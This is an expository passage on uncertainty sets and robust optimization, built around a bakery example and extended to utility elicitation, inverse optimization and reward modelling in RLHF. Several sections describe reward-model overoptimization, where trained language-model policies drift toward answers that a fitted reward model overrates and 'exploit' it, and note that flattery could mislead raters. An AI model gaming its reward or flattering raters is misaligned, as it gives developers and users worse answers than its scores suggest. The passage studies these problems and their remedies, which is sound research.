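The sales record already breaks this assumption mildly, because the baker's decision affects what the baker observes. A baker who makes 110 loaves and ranks the held-out sales never sees a figure above 110. The resulting set contains every future sales figure, and the baker keeps making 110 loaves while demand exceeds 110 on 31% of days.

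The problem is deeper when the decision affects demand itself, which optimizers call decision-dependent uncertainty. Write P_x for the distribution of demand when the baker makes x loaves, and x₀ for the number made while the record was growing. The data support a statement about P_x₀, but the chance constraint now requires

P_x( f(ũ, x) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proofs cover only the second of the two places where the decision x appears. The same gap exists when an AI system's policy moves away from the outputs that people rated.

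Suppose customers like full shelves, and every two extra loaves attract one extra customer. The baker made 100 loaves a day while recording all requests, and average demand was 100. With a perfect estimate of that demand distribution, the baker would make 133 loaves, expecting to run out on 5% of days. But the extra loaves raise average demand to about 116, so the bakery runs out on about 20% of days. A larger sample from the days with 100 loaves would not have helped.

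The baker can collect a new record after each change and use it to reset the stock. The next stocks are 149 and 158 loaves, and later ones approach 166, where the shortage rate is 5%. Each round halves the remaining distance but takes at least another 59 held-out days, and shortages are too frequent in the meantime. If every extra loaf attracted a whole extra customer, the shortage rate would never fall to 5%.

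If the baker knows that each extra loaf attracts at most half a customer, one step is enough, because making 166 loaves from the start is safe. But if customers turn out not to care about full shelves, the baker makes 33 unnecessary loaves every day.

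## How are sets of utilities or rewards built from people's choices?

The bakery's uncertainty sets contained demands, which the baker could count at the end of each day. An uncertainty set can also contain possible descriptions of what a person wants. Nobody can observe a person's wants directly, so analysts infer them from choices, such as answers to questions, past decisions, or judgments about which of two texts is better.

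### Cutting away utility functions

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In the standard theory, a person prefers whichever option has the higher average utility. Suppose the baker's possible profits are $0, $100 and $200. The zero point and scale of a utility function are arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0 and u(200) = 1, which leaves one unknown, w = u(100).

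Let w be the baker's utility for $100, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $200 has utility 1. An analyst offers the baker either $100 for certain or a coin toss for $200 or nothing. The baker takes the $100, so w is at least 0.5. The analyst then raises the chance of winning to 70%, and the baker gambles, so w is at most 0.7. With more outcomes there are more unknowns, but each answer still gives one linear inequality, and the utility functions that satisfy every inequality form a polyhedron. This polyhedron is a value set, a set of utility or reward functions that the analyst treats as possibly correct.

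Preference robust optimization picks the decision x with the highest average utility under the least favourable function in the value set 𝒰:

maximize over x the smallest value of E[u(x)] for u in 𝒰.

Suppose the baker can accept an order that earns $100, or run a market stall that earns $200 with probability 55% and otherwise nothing. The order has utility w, which is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and the stall has expected utility 0.55 whatever w is. The robust choice is the stall, because the order is worth only 0.5 in the worst case, although the order would be better for any w above 0.55, which is three quarters of the interval.

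*Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) gives tractable formulations of such problems. Its sets of utilities can combine a person's answers with general traits, such as risk aversion. If the baker is risk-averse, the utility function is concave, so w is at least 0.5 and the first question was unnecessary.

They also give a version that maximizes the worst certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble. This reverses the choice in the example. If utility rises in straight lines between the three profits and w is 0.7, the stall's certainty equivalent is only about $79, while the order's is always $100. Both versions use the same set, so the result depends on how the analyst measures the worst case as well as on the size of the set.

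If the baker's answers all follow from one utility function, the set is certain to contain that function, with no need for α or ε. The size of the set depends on the questions. An analyst who always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval for w halves it with each answer, so ten answers narrow w to a range of about 0.001.

### Inconsistent answers

This method can't recover from a mistake. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The halving method also makes mistakes impossible to detect, because every question lies inside the interval left by the earlier answers, so the answers never contradict each other. Overlapping questions can produce contradictory answers, but then no utility function satisfies them all and the set is empty.

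*Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) uses integer optimization to handle human inconsistency. A simple way to do this is to give each answer i a variable zᵢ that equals 1 if the answer is a mistake and 0 otherwise, and to require Σzᵢ ≤ k. Suppose a third answer from the baker implies that w is at least 0.8, which contradicts the second. With k = 1, w can lie between 0.5 and 0.7 if the third answer was the mistake, or between 0.8 and 1 if the second was. The value set now has a gap, so the optimizer has to check both pieces.

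This also inverts a hypothesis test. The statistic is the number of answers that conflict with a given utility function, and k is the threshold. If 20 answers each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that more than three are wrong is 1.6%. The set of utility functions that conflict with at most three answers therefore has at most a 1.6% chance of excluding the true one. But the analyst has to know the error rate, and people probably make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good.

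### Sizing a set from observed decisions

Often the only data available are decisions people made for their own reasons. Inverse optimization looks for the objective that would have made those decisions optimal. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform whose operators know which routes drivers took and want to suggest routes the drivers will accept.

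A driver who spends ten extra minutes to avoid a $3 toll values a minute at no more than 30 cents. One who pays $6 to save ten minutes values a minute at 60 cents or more. Suppose the platform's best single estimate, from the first part of its records, is 20 cents. The method then has three steps:

1. For each held-out decision, find the value closest to the estimate that would make the decision optimal. The score is the distance to that value, which is 0 for the first driver and 40 cents for the second.
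2. Use the ranking rule of conformal prediction to pick one of these scores.
3. Include every value within that distance of the estimate.

(With many cost weights, Lin and colleagues measure the distance as an angle, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which route is best.)

With probability at least 1 − ε, the resulting set contains a parameter that explains the next driver's decision. It may not contain the true parameter. Suppose every driver in the records faced the $3 toll and avoided it. Any value up to 30 cents explains all their decisions, so an estimate of 5 cents has a score of zero every time. The calibrated set then contains only 5 cents, and it passes every check even if a minute is really worth 25 cents.

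Lin and colleagues also bound the loss under the true parameter, but to do so they assume that people's average perception lies within a distance σ of the truth. The bound grows with σ, and one can't determine σ from the decisions alone.

The set can still improve decisions. In one of their examples, the second of two basic plans actually costs u times as much as the first. A common method of inverse optimization converges on cost weights under which the two plans tie, which leads to a random mixture of them. For u = 100, the average loss is 35. Robust optimization with a set around the same estimate picks the cheaper plan, for a loss of zero.

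They also simulated 1,000 people who chose routes through a network or packed items into a knapsack, each of whom misperceived the true costs or values. Compared with a single estimate, the calibrated set reduced the average loss under the true parameters by 20% to 30% for the routes and by 40% to 57% for the knapsack. The target coverage hardly affected these results once it exceeded 50%. The set did not help when there were only 160 decisions to divide between estimation and calibration.

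### From comparisons to a reward interval

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, the language model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

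Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

People often choose the option with the lower reward when the two rewards are close, and rarely when they are far apart, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a fixed error rate. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability of either choice, so comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards.

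Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A. For a reward difference d, the log-likelihood is

70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The likelihood is highest at p = 0.7, which gives d = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Its large-sample standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.22. The usual test at α = 5% keeps every value of d within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate.

| Record | Reward differences the test keeps | Share of people who prefer A |
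|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0.42 to 1.27 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.98 | 67% to 73% |

These intervals assume independent verdicts. If the 100 verdicts came from ten people who each judged the same pair ten times and never changed their minds, there would be only ten independent observations. The interval would run from −0.51 to 2.20, and B could be the better answer.

### The worst reward in a confidence ellipsoid

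A data set often has only one verdict for each pair of answers, so the reward has to depend on features that different answers share. In the simplest case, the reward of answer y to prompt x is θᵀφ(x, y), where φ lists the answer's features and θ contains their unknown weights. Let zᵢ be the features of the preferred answer in comparison i minus those of the rejected one. The fitted weights θ̂ maximize the log-likelihood

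−Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−θᵀzᵢ)).

The confidence region in large samples is an ellipsoid around θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ Γ, where H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here pᵢ is the fitted probability of verdict i, and Γ is the chi-squared threshold with one degree of freedom for each weight. With a single weight and 70 verdicts out of 100, H is 21 and Γ is 3.84, which again gives the interval from 0.42 to 1.27.

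To judge a new policy, let v be the average features of its answers minus those of the starting policy's answers. The new policy's smallest gain in reward over the ellipsoid is

θ̂ᵀv − √Γ · √(vᵀH⁻¹v).

The second term is a safety margin, like the one for a robust constraint over an ellipsoid. It is large for changes that the comparisons hardly tested. A robust policy maximizes the whole expression.

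Suppose the answers in 1,000 comparisons differ by one correct fact and by 50 words, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in half of them. The fitted reward is 0.85 for each additional fact and also 0.85 for every 500 additional words. At α = 5%, the worst cases are very different:

| Change in the policy's answers | Fitted gain | Safety margin | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more correct fact | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
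| 500 more words | 0.85 | 1.69 | −0.84 |

The fitted reward model rates both changes equally, but the robust policy adds facts and avoids the extra length. The comparisons support only a weak claim about 50 words, and the second row extends that claim to ten times as many.

This margin comes from a sampling argument, but it becomes very large in a realistic reward model. √Γ is 2.4 standard errors with two weights and 65 with 4,096. Even if the standard errors stayed the same, the margin for one more fact would rise to about 4.5, and the robust policy would not add the fact. The ellipsoid is also built on fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features from data and may learn the wrong ones.

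### Rewards for single answers

Recent methods mostly place uncertainty on the rewards themselves instead of using the ellipsoid. One approach is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a reward interval, which is the average of such an ensemble plus or minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. It uses the intervals to choose which pairs of answers to label, and a language model labels them in place of people. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. It also beat choosing the pairs with the widest intervals, so the questions that would narrow a value set fastest weren't the most useful for training. The researchers measured the quality of the trained models, not how often an interval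 contains the reward it is meant to contain.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat each answer's reward as a random quantity r with an estimated distribution. They allow any other distribution as the worst case, but add a penalty of b times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the estimate. The worst-case reward is then

−b log E[exp(−r/b)].

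Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and a fifth gives it −1. For very large b, the formula gives their average, 1.4. For b = 1 it gives 0.43, and as b approaches zero it falls to the lowest score, −1. If r follows a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2b. Researchers had separately used the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, and all three are special cases or approximations of the formula. In the example, however, the variance rule with b = 0.25 gives −2.2, which is lower than any of the five scores.

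The value of b doesn't correspond to a confidence level. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average of the worst-case distribution is s/b standard deviations lower, so the allowance is larger for answers with more uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the existing penalty for moving away from the starting policy, though they acknowledge that the two play different roles. Their paper has no experiments, and they warn that the variance is useful only if it tracks real uncertainty. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

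### Rewards for a whole prompt

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) build a single set for the rewards of all possible answers to a prompt. It contains every list of rewards, one per answer, whose absolute differences from the fitted rewards add up to at most δ. They start from distributions over users with different rewards, but a policy's average reward depends only on the users' average reward for each answer, so an answer that half the users rate 1 and half rate −1 counts the same as one that everyone rates 0.

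They argue that maximizing the worst reward over this set is too cautious, so they minimize the worst regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function. This can change the baker's choice. The order can be worse than the stall by at most 0.05, but the stall can be worse than the order by 0.15, so minimizing the worst regret favours the order.

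Suppose a prompt has three answers with fitted rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table shows the probability that each criterion assigns to each answer.

| δ | Best worst-case reward | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |

The worst case for reward takes the full δ away from the answer with the highest probability, so maximizing worst-case reward leads the policy to spread its probabilities evenly. Minimizing worst-case regret preserves more of the fitted ranking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if this ranking is correct, the regret approach earns at least as much true reward as the reward approach. But the ranking may be wrong for unusual answers that turn up in training because the reward model overrates them.

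They tune the radius δ instead of deriving it from the number of human comparisons. In a pilot, they score some of the starting policy's answers with both the fitted reward model and a stronger one, and use the differences to set an initial δ. They then increase δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The radius therefore reflects how much two reward models disagree, not how far a reward model is from people.

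### Comparisons and answers as elements of the set

A set can also contain distributions of comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the set of all distributions within a total variation distance ρ of the training data. If ρ is 10%, the algorithm moves a tenth of each batch's total weight from the comparisons that the reward model predicts best to the one it predicts worst. That comparison may be informative, or the rater may have clicked the wrong button.

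Mandal and colleagues' theorem shows how quickly the algorithm approaches the best solution for a given ρ, but it doesn't determine which ρ would cover future data. They report better average accuracy on data sets not used for training, and a marked improvement on reasoning tasks. The protection is mainly against unfamiliar prompts. When they later train the policy, they vary the prompts but keep a single fitted reward function, so training still favors answers that this function overrates.

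Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, construct an ellipsoid around the starting policy's typical answers. Their reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and they measure its Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's answers. If these lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance has a chi-squared distribution, so they can set the ellipsoid's boundary to flag 1% of the starting policy's answers.

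Across four language models and 15 data sets, the answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers, whereas normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the starting distribution. Another model, GPT-4, judged which answers were exploitative. The test only detects unusual answers, so it could also flag a good answer of a kind that the starting policy never gave.

| Method | What the set contains | How the researchers choose its size | What they measure |
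|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | A reward interval for each answer | Chosen multiple of ensemble disagreement | Quality of trained models per label |
| Hahami and colleagues | Reward distributions for each answer, with a penalty for distance | Existing training penalty | Nothing; theory only |
| Wang, Liu and Blanchet | Lists of rewards for each prompt | Pilot against a stronger reward model, then tuning | Score from a separate reward model |
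| Mandal and colleagues | Distributions of comparisons and prompts | Radius taken as given | Performance on unfamiliar data |
| Miao and colleagues | Familiar answers | Chi-squared threshold | Detection of exploitative answers, and GPT-4's preferences |

Only the chi-squared threshold comes from a sampling distribution, and it applies to answers, not to rewards. The ellipsoid's size is derived from the number of observations, but none of the five methods derives the size of a set of rewards from the number of human comparisons.

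### Optimizing away from the compared answers

Even a correctly sized ellipsoid is reliable only if the fitted model is right for answers unlike those people compared. This matters in RLHF because training moves the policy towards answers with high fitted rewards, including answers whose fitted rewards are too high.

In 2023, Gao and others trained policies against a fitted reward model and scored them with a stronger "gold" model that stood in for people. The fitted reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. In 2024, two groups reported that using ensembles of reward models reduced this problem. According to Hahami and colleagues, one of these groups also noted that the members of an ensemble can share errors and so all overrate the same answer.

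Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared several of these remedies in 2026. They trained a small language model (half a billion parameters) on prompts from a public data set and scored its answers with a separate gold model. The fitted reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs, and the fitted reward at that point. Both rewards are measured as improvements over the starting policy.

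| Training method | Highest gold reward | Fitted reward at that point | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard algorithm) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO (standard algorithm) | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| InfoRM, the reward model of Miao and colleagues | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
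| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Minimizing regret gave the best result, but the other protective methods in the table did worse than the two standard algorithms without protection. This conflicts with the earlier results for ensembles and with those of Miao and colleagues, who found consistent improvements from InfoRM when GPT-4 judged the answers. The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference.

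The regret method's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers used a stronger reward model to set and tune its radius, and no people judged the final answers. Reaching the highest gold reward also depends on knowing when to stop training. Under every method, further training could lower the gold reward, so the regret set delayed the problem without removing it.

The last column shows how far training can move a policy. If the old policy gave a set of answers with total probability q, and the new policy gives only those answers in the same proportions, the KL divergence is log(1/q). A divergence of 14 is enough for a policy to give only answers that used to appear once in a million times, and the policies in the table had moved further than that. Comparisons of the old answers may therefore provide almost no information about the new ones. These figures don't prove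 that the new answers were bad, because a long answer can accumulate a large divergence through harmless changes of wording.

Suppose the fitted reward is exactly right except on those one-in-a-million answers, which it overrates by 10 points. The average error under the starting policy is 0.00001 points, and it would take about three million sampled answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. After training has concentrated the policy on these answers, the average error is 10 points.

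Wang, Liu and Blanchet justify their growing radius with a bound on this error. For every λ > 0, the average absolute error under the new policy is at most

(1/λ) × [ KL divergence + log E₀ exp(λ × absolute error) ],

where E₀ is the average over the starting policy's answers. In the example, the bound falls towards 10, the actual average error, as λ grows, and is already within 0.01 of it at λ = 2. But someone who didn't already know about the rare errors couldn't calculate the second term, because it depends on the true rewards. The researchers treat it as a constant and tune the multiplier of the KL divergence.

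More comparisons of the old answers would narrow the ellipsoid without revealing such errors. Developers can ask people to compare the new policy's answers and then refit the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues refit their reward model after every batch of labels, but they take the answers from a fixed pool of 30 language models, so their data don't change with the policy. Even if developers collect new comparisons, the next round of training changes the policy again, just as each new stock level changed the bakery's demand.

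## Does human feedback sample a true value?

Checking whether a value set is large enough requires first deciding which value it should contain. Suppose 100 people compare two answers from an AI system and 70 prefer answer A. Any confidence level computed from those votes refers to a target, which could be at least five different things.

### What a value set might have to contain

The easiest target is the next rater's vote. Like tomorrow's demand, it will eventually be observed, and the 100 votes are a sample of it if the next rater comes from the same pool and sees the same question. But a prediction set that contains the next vote 95% of the time gives very little information, because it has to include both A and B. Either one alone would miss at least 30% of votes.

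An average over a population can mean two things. One is the share of people who would choose A, which the votes sample if the raters are a random sample of the population. The other is how much better A is for people on average. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's regret method targets this average reward, which they call unobserved. Votes do not sample it, because a vote shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

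A third target is the parameter of a choice model, such as the reward difference of 0.85 that the Bradley–Terry model gives for a 70% vote. Nobody observes this parameter either, but if the model is true, the parameter determines how people vote, so the interval from 0.42 to 1.27 covers it with the stated confidence. If the model is false, the interval shrinks toward the pseudo-true parameter as votes accumulate.

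The target could also be the judgement a person would reach after checking the facts and hearing objections. Quick votes sample that judgement only if haste causes no systematic error. Suppose 70% of people prefer a confident answer when they first see it, but only 40% prefer it after learning that it contains a mistake. Collecting more quick votes would make the estimate of the 70% more precise but give no information about the 40%, which is the target here.

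Finally, a person may have no single true value to find. Someone who compares a gentle answer with a blunt one may think neither is better without thinking them equally good. Such preferences are incomplete, but a form with two buttons still records a vote. Decision theorists often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and count one option as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. This set looks like a value set, but it describes the person exactly, so more data should not shrink it to a single function.

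### Three readings of a 70% vote

The Bradley–Terry model treats the vote as if each person had a 70% chance of choosing A. Two other populations would produce the same vote.

| What people are like | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would press a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
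| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A and 60% click at random | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Anonymous votes, one per person, provide only the first column of percentages, which is the same for all three.

Suppose the second row is true and 100,000 people vote. The Bradley–Terry interval for the reward difference narrows to between 0.83 and 0.86, but nobody in this population has a preference of that strength. A person with a reward difference of 0.85 would choose B 30% of the time, whereas each person here always gives the same answer. The interval still correctly predicts how often a randomly chosen person will vote for A. But a developer who took it for a mild preference that everyone shares, and gave everyone A, would give 30% of users the wrong answer every time. Asking each user once would avoid that.

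Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much the votes leave open. They describe a question by three numbers:

- μ is the average direction of preference, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A.
- V is lasting disagreement, the variance between people in their own average direction.
- h is the share of responses that express no preference, which a two-button form turns into a coin toss.

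The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, so a 70% vote gives μ = 0.4. Every combination of the other two numbers with

h ≤ 1 − |μ| and V ≤ 1 − h − μ²

fits the votes equally well. For the 70% vote, h can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and V can reach 0.84 if h is zero. No test on anonymous votes can distinguish two populations in this range better than a coin toss would.

Extra questions can reveal V and h. Asking people the same question twice reveals V, which is twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. In the second row of the table, the gap is 42 percentage points, so V is 0.84. A "no preference" button reveals h. Both methods have limits. The repeat method used by Saravanan and colleagues assumes that a person's two answers are independent once the person's type is fixed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, wavering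 will look like firm disagreement. Under the bound that Saravanan and colleagues prove, measuring V for a single question to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 ordinary votes. A normal approximation needs only a few hundred pairs if there are plenty of ordinary votes. Their experiments use synthetic data built from the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show which kind of population is common.

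### How steady are people's answers?

In 2022, the raters who helped OpenAI train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. That figure belongs to the first column of the table, so we can't tell from it whether the other 27% came from wavering, firm disagreement or indifference.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The other 24 include any move to "about the same", so not all of them were reversals. The rate was 74% when participants had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Someone with an 80% chance of picking one answer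 and a 20% chance of picking the other in every pair would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

The form let people say they had no preference, and 148 of the 821 judgments in the main data (18%) were "about the same". The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, so indifference may be more common among ordinary pairs. Because of the low consistency, they tested their reward model only on clear preferences. This makes the data cleaner, but a set sized on those pairs covers only preferences that people feel strongly about.

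Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unstable answers in two existing data sets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real opinion. Because they selected the cases for this difference, the results show that instability exists but not how common it is.

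In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording, with 281 pairs of ratings between them. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm under one wording and 0 under another. Three pairs are weak evidence for a general rate, and a rater might see a difference that the researchers did not. In the researchers' own small survey, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content.

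These findings fit older research. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic documented preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. For such a person, the target could be the average of their choices over many contexts, and choosing A in 75% of them would be a weak but real preference. Votes can estimate that average only if they come from a sample of those contexts, and thousands of votes collected with one form and one wording all come from a single context.

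The instability doesn't always average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the majority verdict depends on whose answers count, and a larger sample of the same raters wouldn't settle that.

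Consistency alone doesn't prove that raters are answering the intended question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently while they keep disagreeing with each other, because they define the word differently.

### What pooled comparisons estimate

Developers usually pool everyone's votes and fit one reward to each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people differ and the data cover all pairs of answers equally, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

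The Borda count can contradict a majority. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A gets 55% of the votes against each of the other answers. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, so the fitted reward puts B first. Without C, the fitted reward would put A first. A confidence region around these rewards therefore describes a quantity that depends on which answers the developers chose to compare.

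Human feedback can also contradict the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI system that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of students find information about a grant for low-income students slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% vote against the information. If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't identify how options rank by average benefit.

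The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That condition doesn't hold here because students differ far more about the grant than about other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on real data, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both preferred it 25.1% of the time, although neither group of raters had been asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

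They suggest estimating a spread of rewards for each answer, and this spread widened when they combined the two halves. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no M-estimator, a class that includes maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate how much people's reward differences vary without information about who gave which preference. An estimated spread can indicate a mixture, but its size depends on the model's assumptions.

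### Many rewards, the same choices

Studying one person at a time removes the mixture, but some ambiguity remains. Different reward functions can produce identical data even with an unlimited sample, so the true reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions can't be told apart in this way in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

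One of their results is that a person who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. If someone who never makes mistakes chooses A over B, we learn that they prefer A but not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so we can infer its size from their error rate. But this works only if the assumed pattern of errors is right. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99% vote implies a reward difference 5.4 times as large as a 70% vote does, but only 4.4 times as large if errors follow a bell curve.

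Some ambiguity about rewards does no harm. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and Skalse and colleagues show that many kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. But when a decision involves chance, the sizes of the differences between rewards matter. To judge a policy that usually gives excellent answers and occasionally a terrible one, a developer has to know how much worse the terrible one is.

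Ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, one worth 10 points and the other 0. Someone who learns only from people's decisions to take the action can infer at most that it is worth 5 points on average, so a reward function with the two values swapped fits those decisions equally well. If the probability of the first outcome later rises to 90%, the action is worth 9 points under the original reward function and 1 under the swapped one.

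These results assume that people choose in the way the learning algorithm supposes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour. Take the driver who spent ten extra minutes to avoid a $3 toll. At least three explanations fit:

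- The driver wants to save money and is good at it.
- The driver wants to spend money and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The driver wants nothing and follows a habit.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out a single reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not single out the sensible driver. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. They argue that the habit explanation is among the simplest of all, and that the reversed driver is about as simple as the sensible one. Their argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition, so parts of it are only semi-formal.

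A value set would be useless for robust optimization if it contained every reward function that fits, because it would also contain the opposite of each one. Any change to an AI system's policy that gains 5 points under one function loses 5 under its opposite, so the worst-case gain is never above zero and the robust choice is to change nothing.

Few people would take the reversed driver seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest they should. They conclude that learning values requires normative assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake, and note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model contains one such assumption, that the better answer always gets more than half the votes. This assumption is often sensible, but α doesn't include the risk that it is wrong. If flattery misled most raters, the votes would look the same as if flattering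 answers really were better.

### When no reward function survives the test

A hypothesis test can still show that a model of values is false. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. No single reward function can produce these majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

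Pearson's test can detect this. Applied to all three pairs together at α = 5%, it rejects any candidate reward function whose statistic is above 7.81. The candidate with the lowest statistic gives all three answers the same reward. With 30 votes on each pair, split 20 to 10, its statistic is 10, so the test rejects every reward function and the confidence region is empty. With 15 votes on each pair, split 10 to 5, its statistic is 5, so some candidates remain in the region.

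An empty region is evidence against the model itself, because at most 5% of samples would produce one if the model were right.

When the region is nearly empty, its size is misleading. With 18 votes on each pair, all split 9 to 9, the test keeps reward differences of up to about 1.0. If the votes form a cycle with splits of 12 to 6, it keeps differences only up to about 0.5. The contradictory votes give the smaller region, which looks like more precise knowledge. It is worth checking how well the best candidate fits before trusting a small region.

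The confidence ellipsoid for a reward model cannot give this warning, because it is centred on the fitted weights and so always contains them, however badly they fit the data.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. In their model, at least three raters each draw a ranking of the answers at random, with some rankings more probable than others, and the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. This doesn't show how often real raters produce cycles that affect a decision, because the rankings are random and the result counts even a single cycle among hundreds of poor answers, which would hardly matter.

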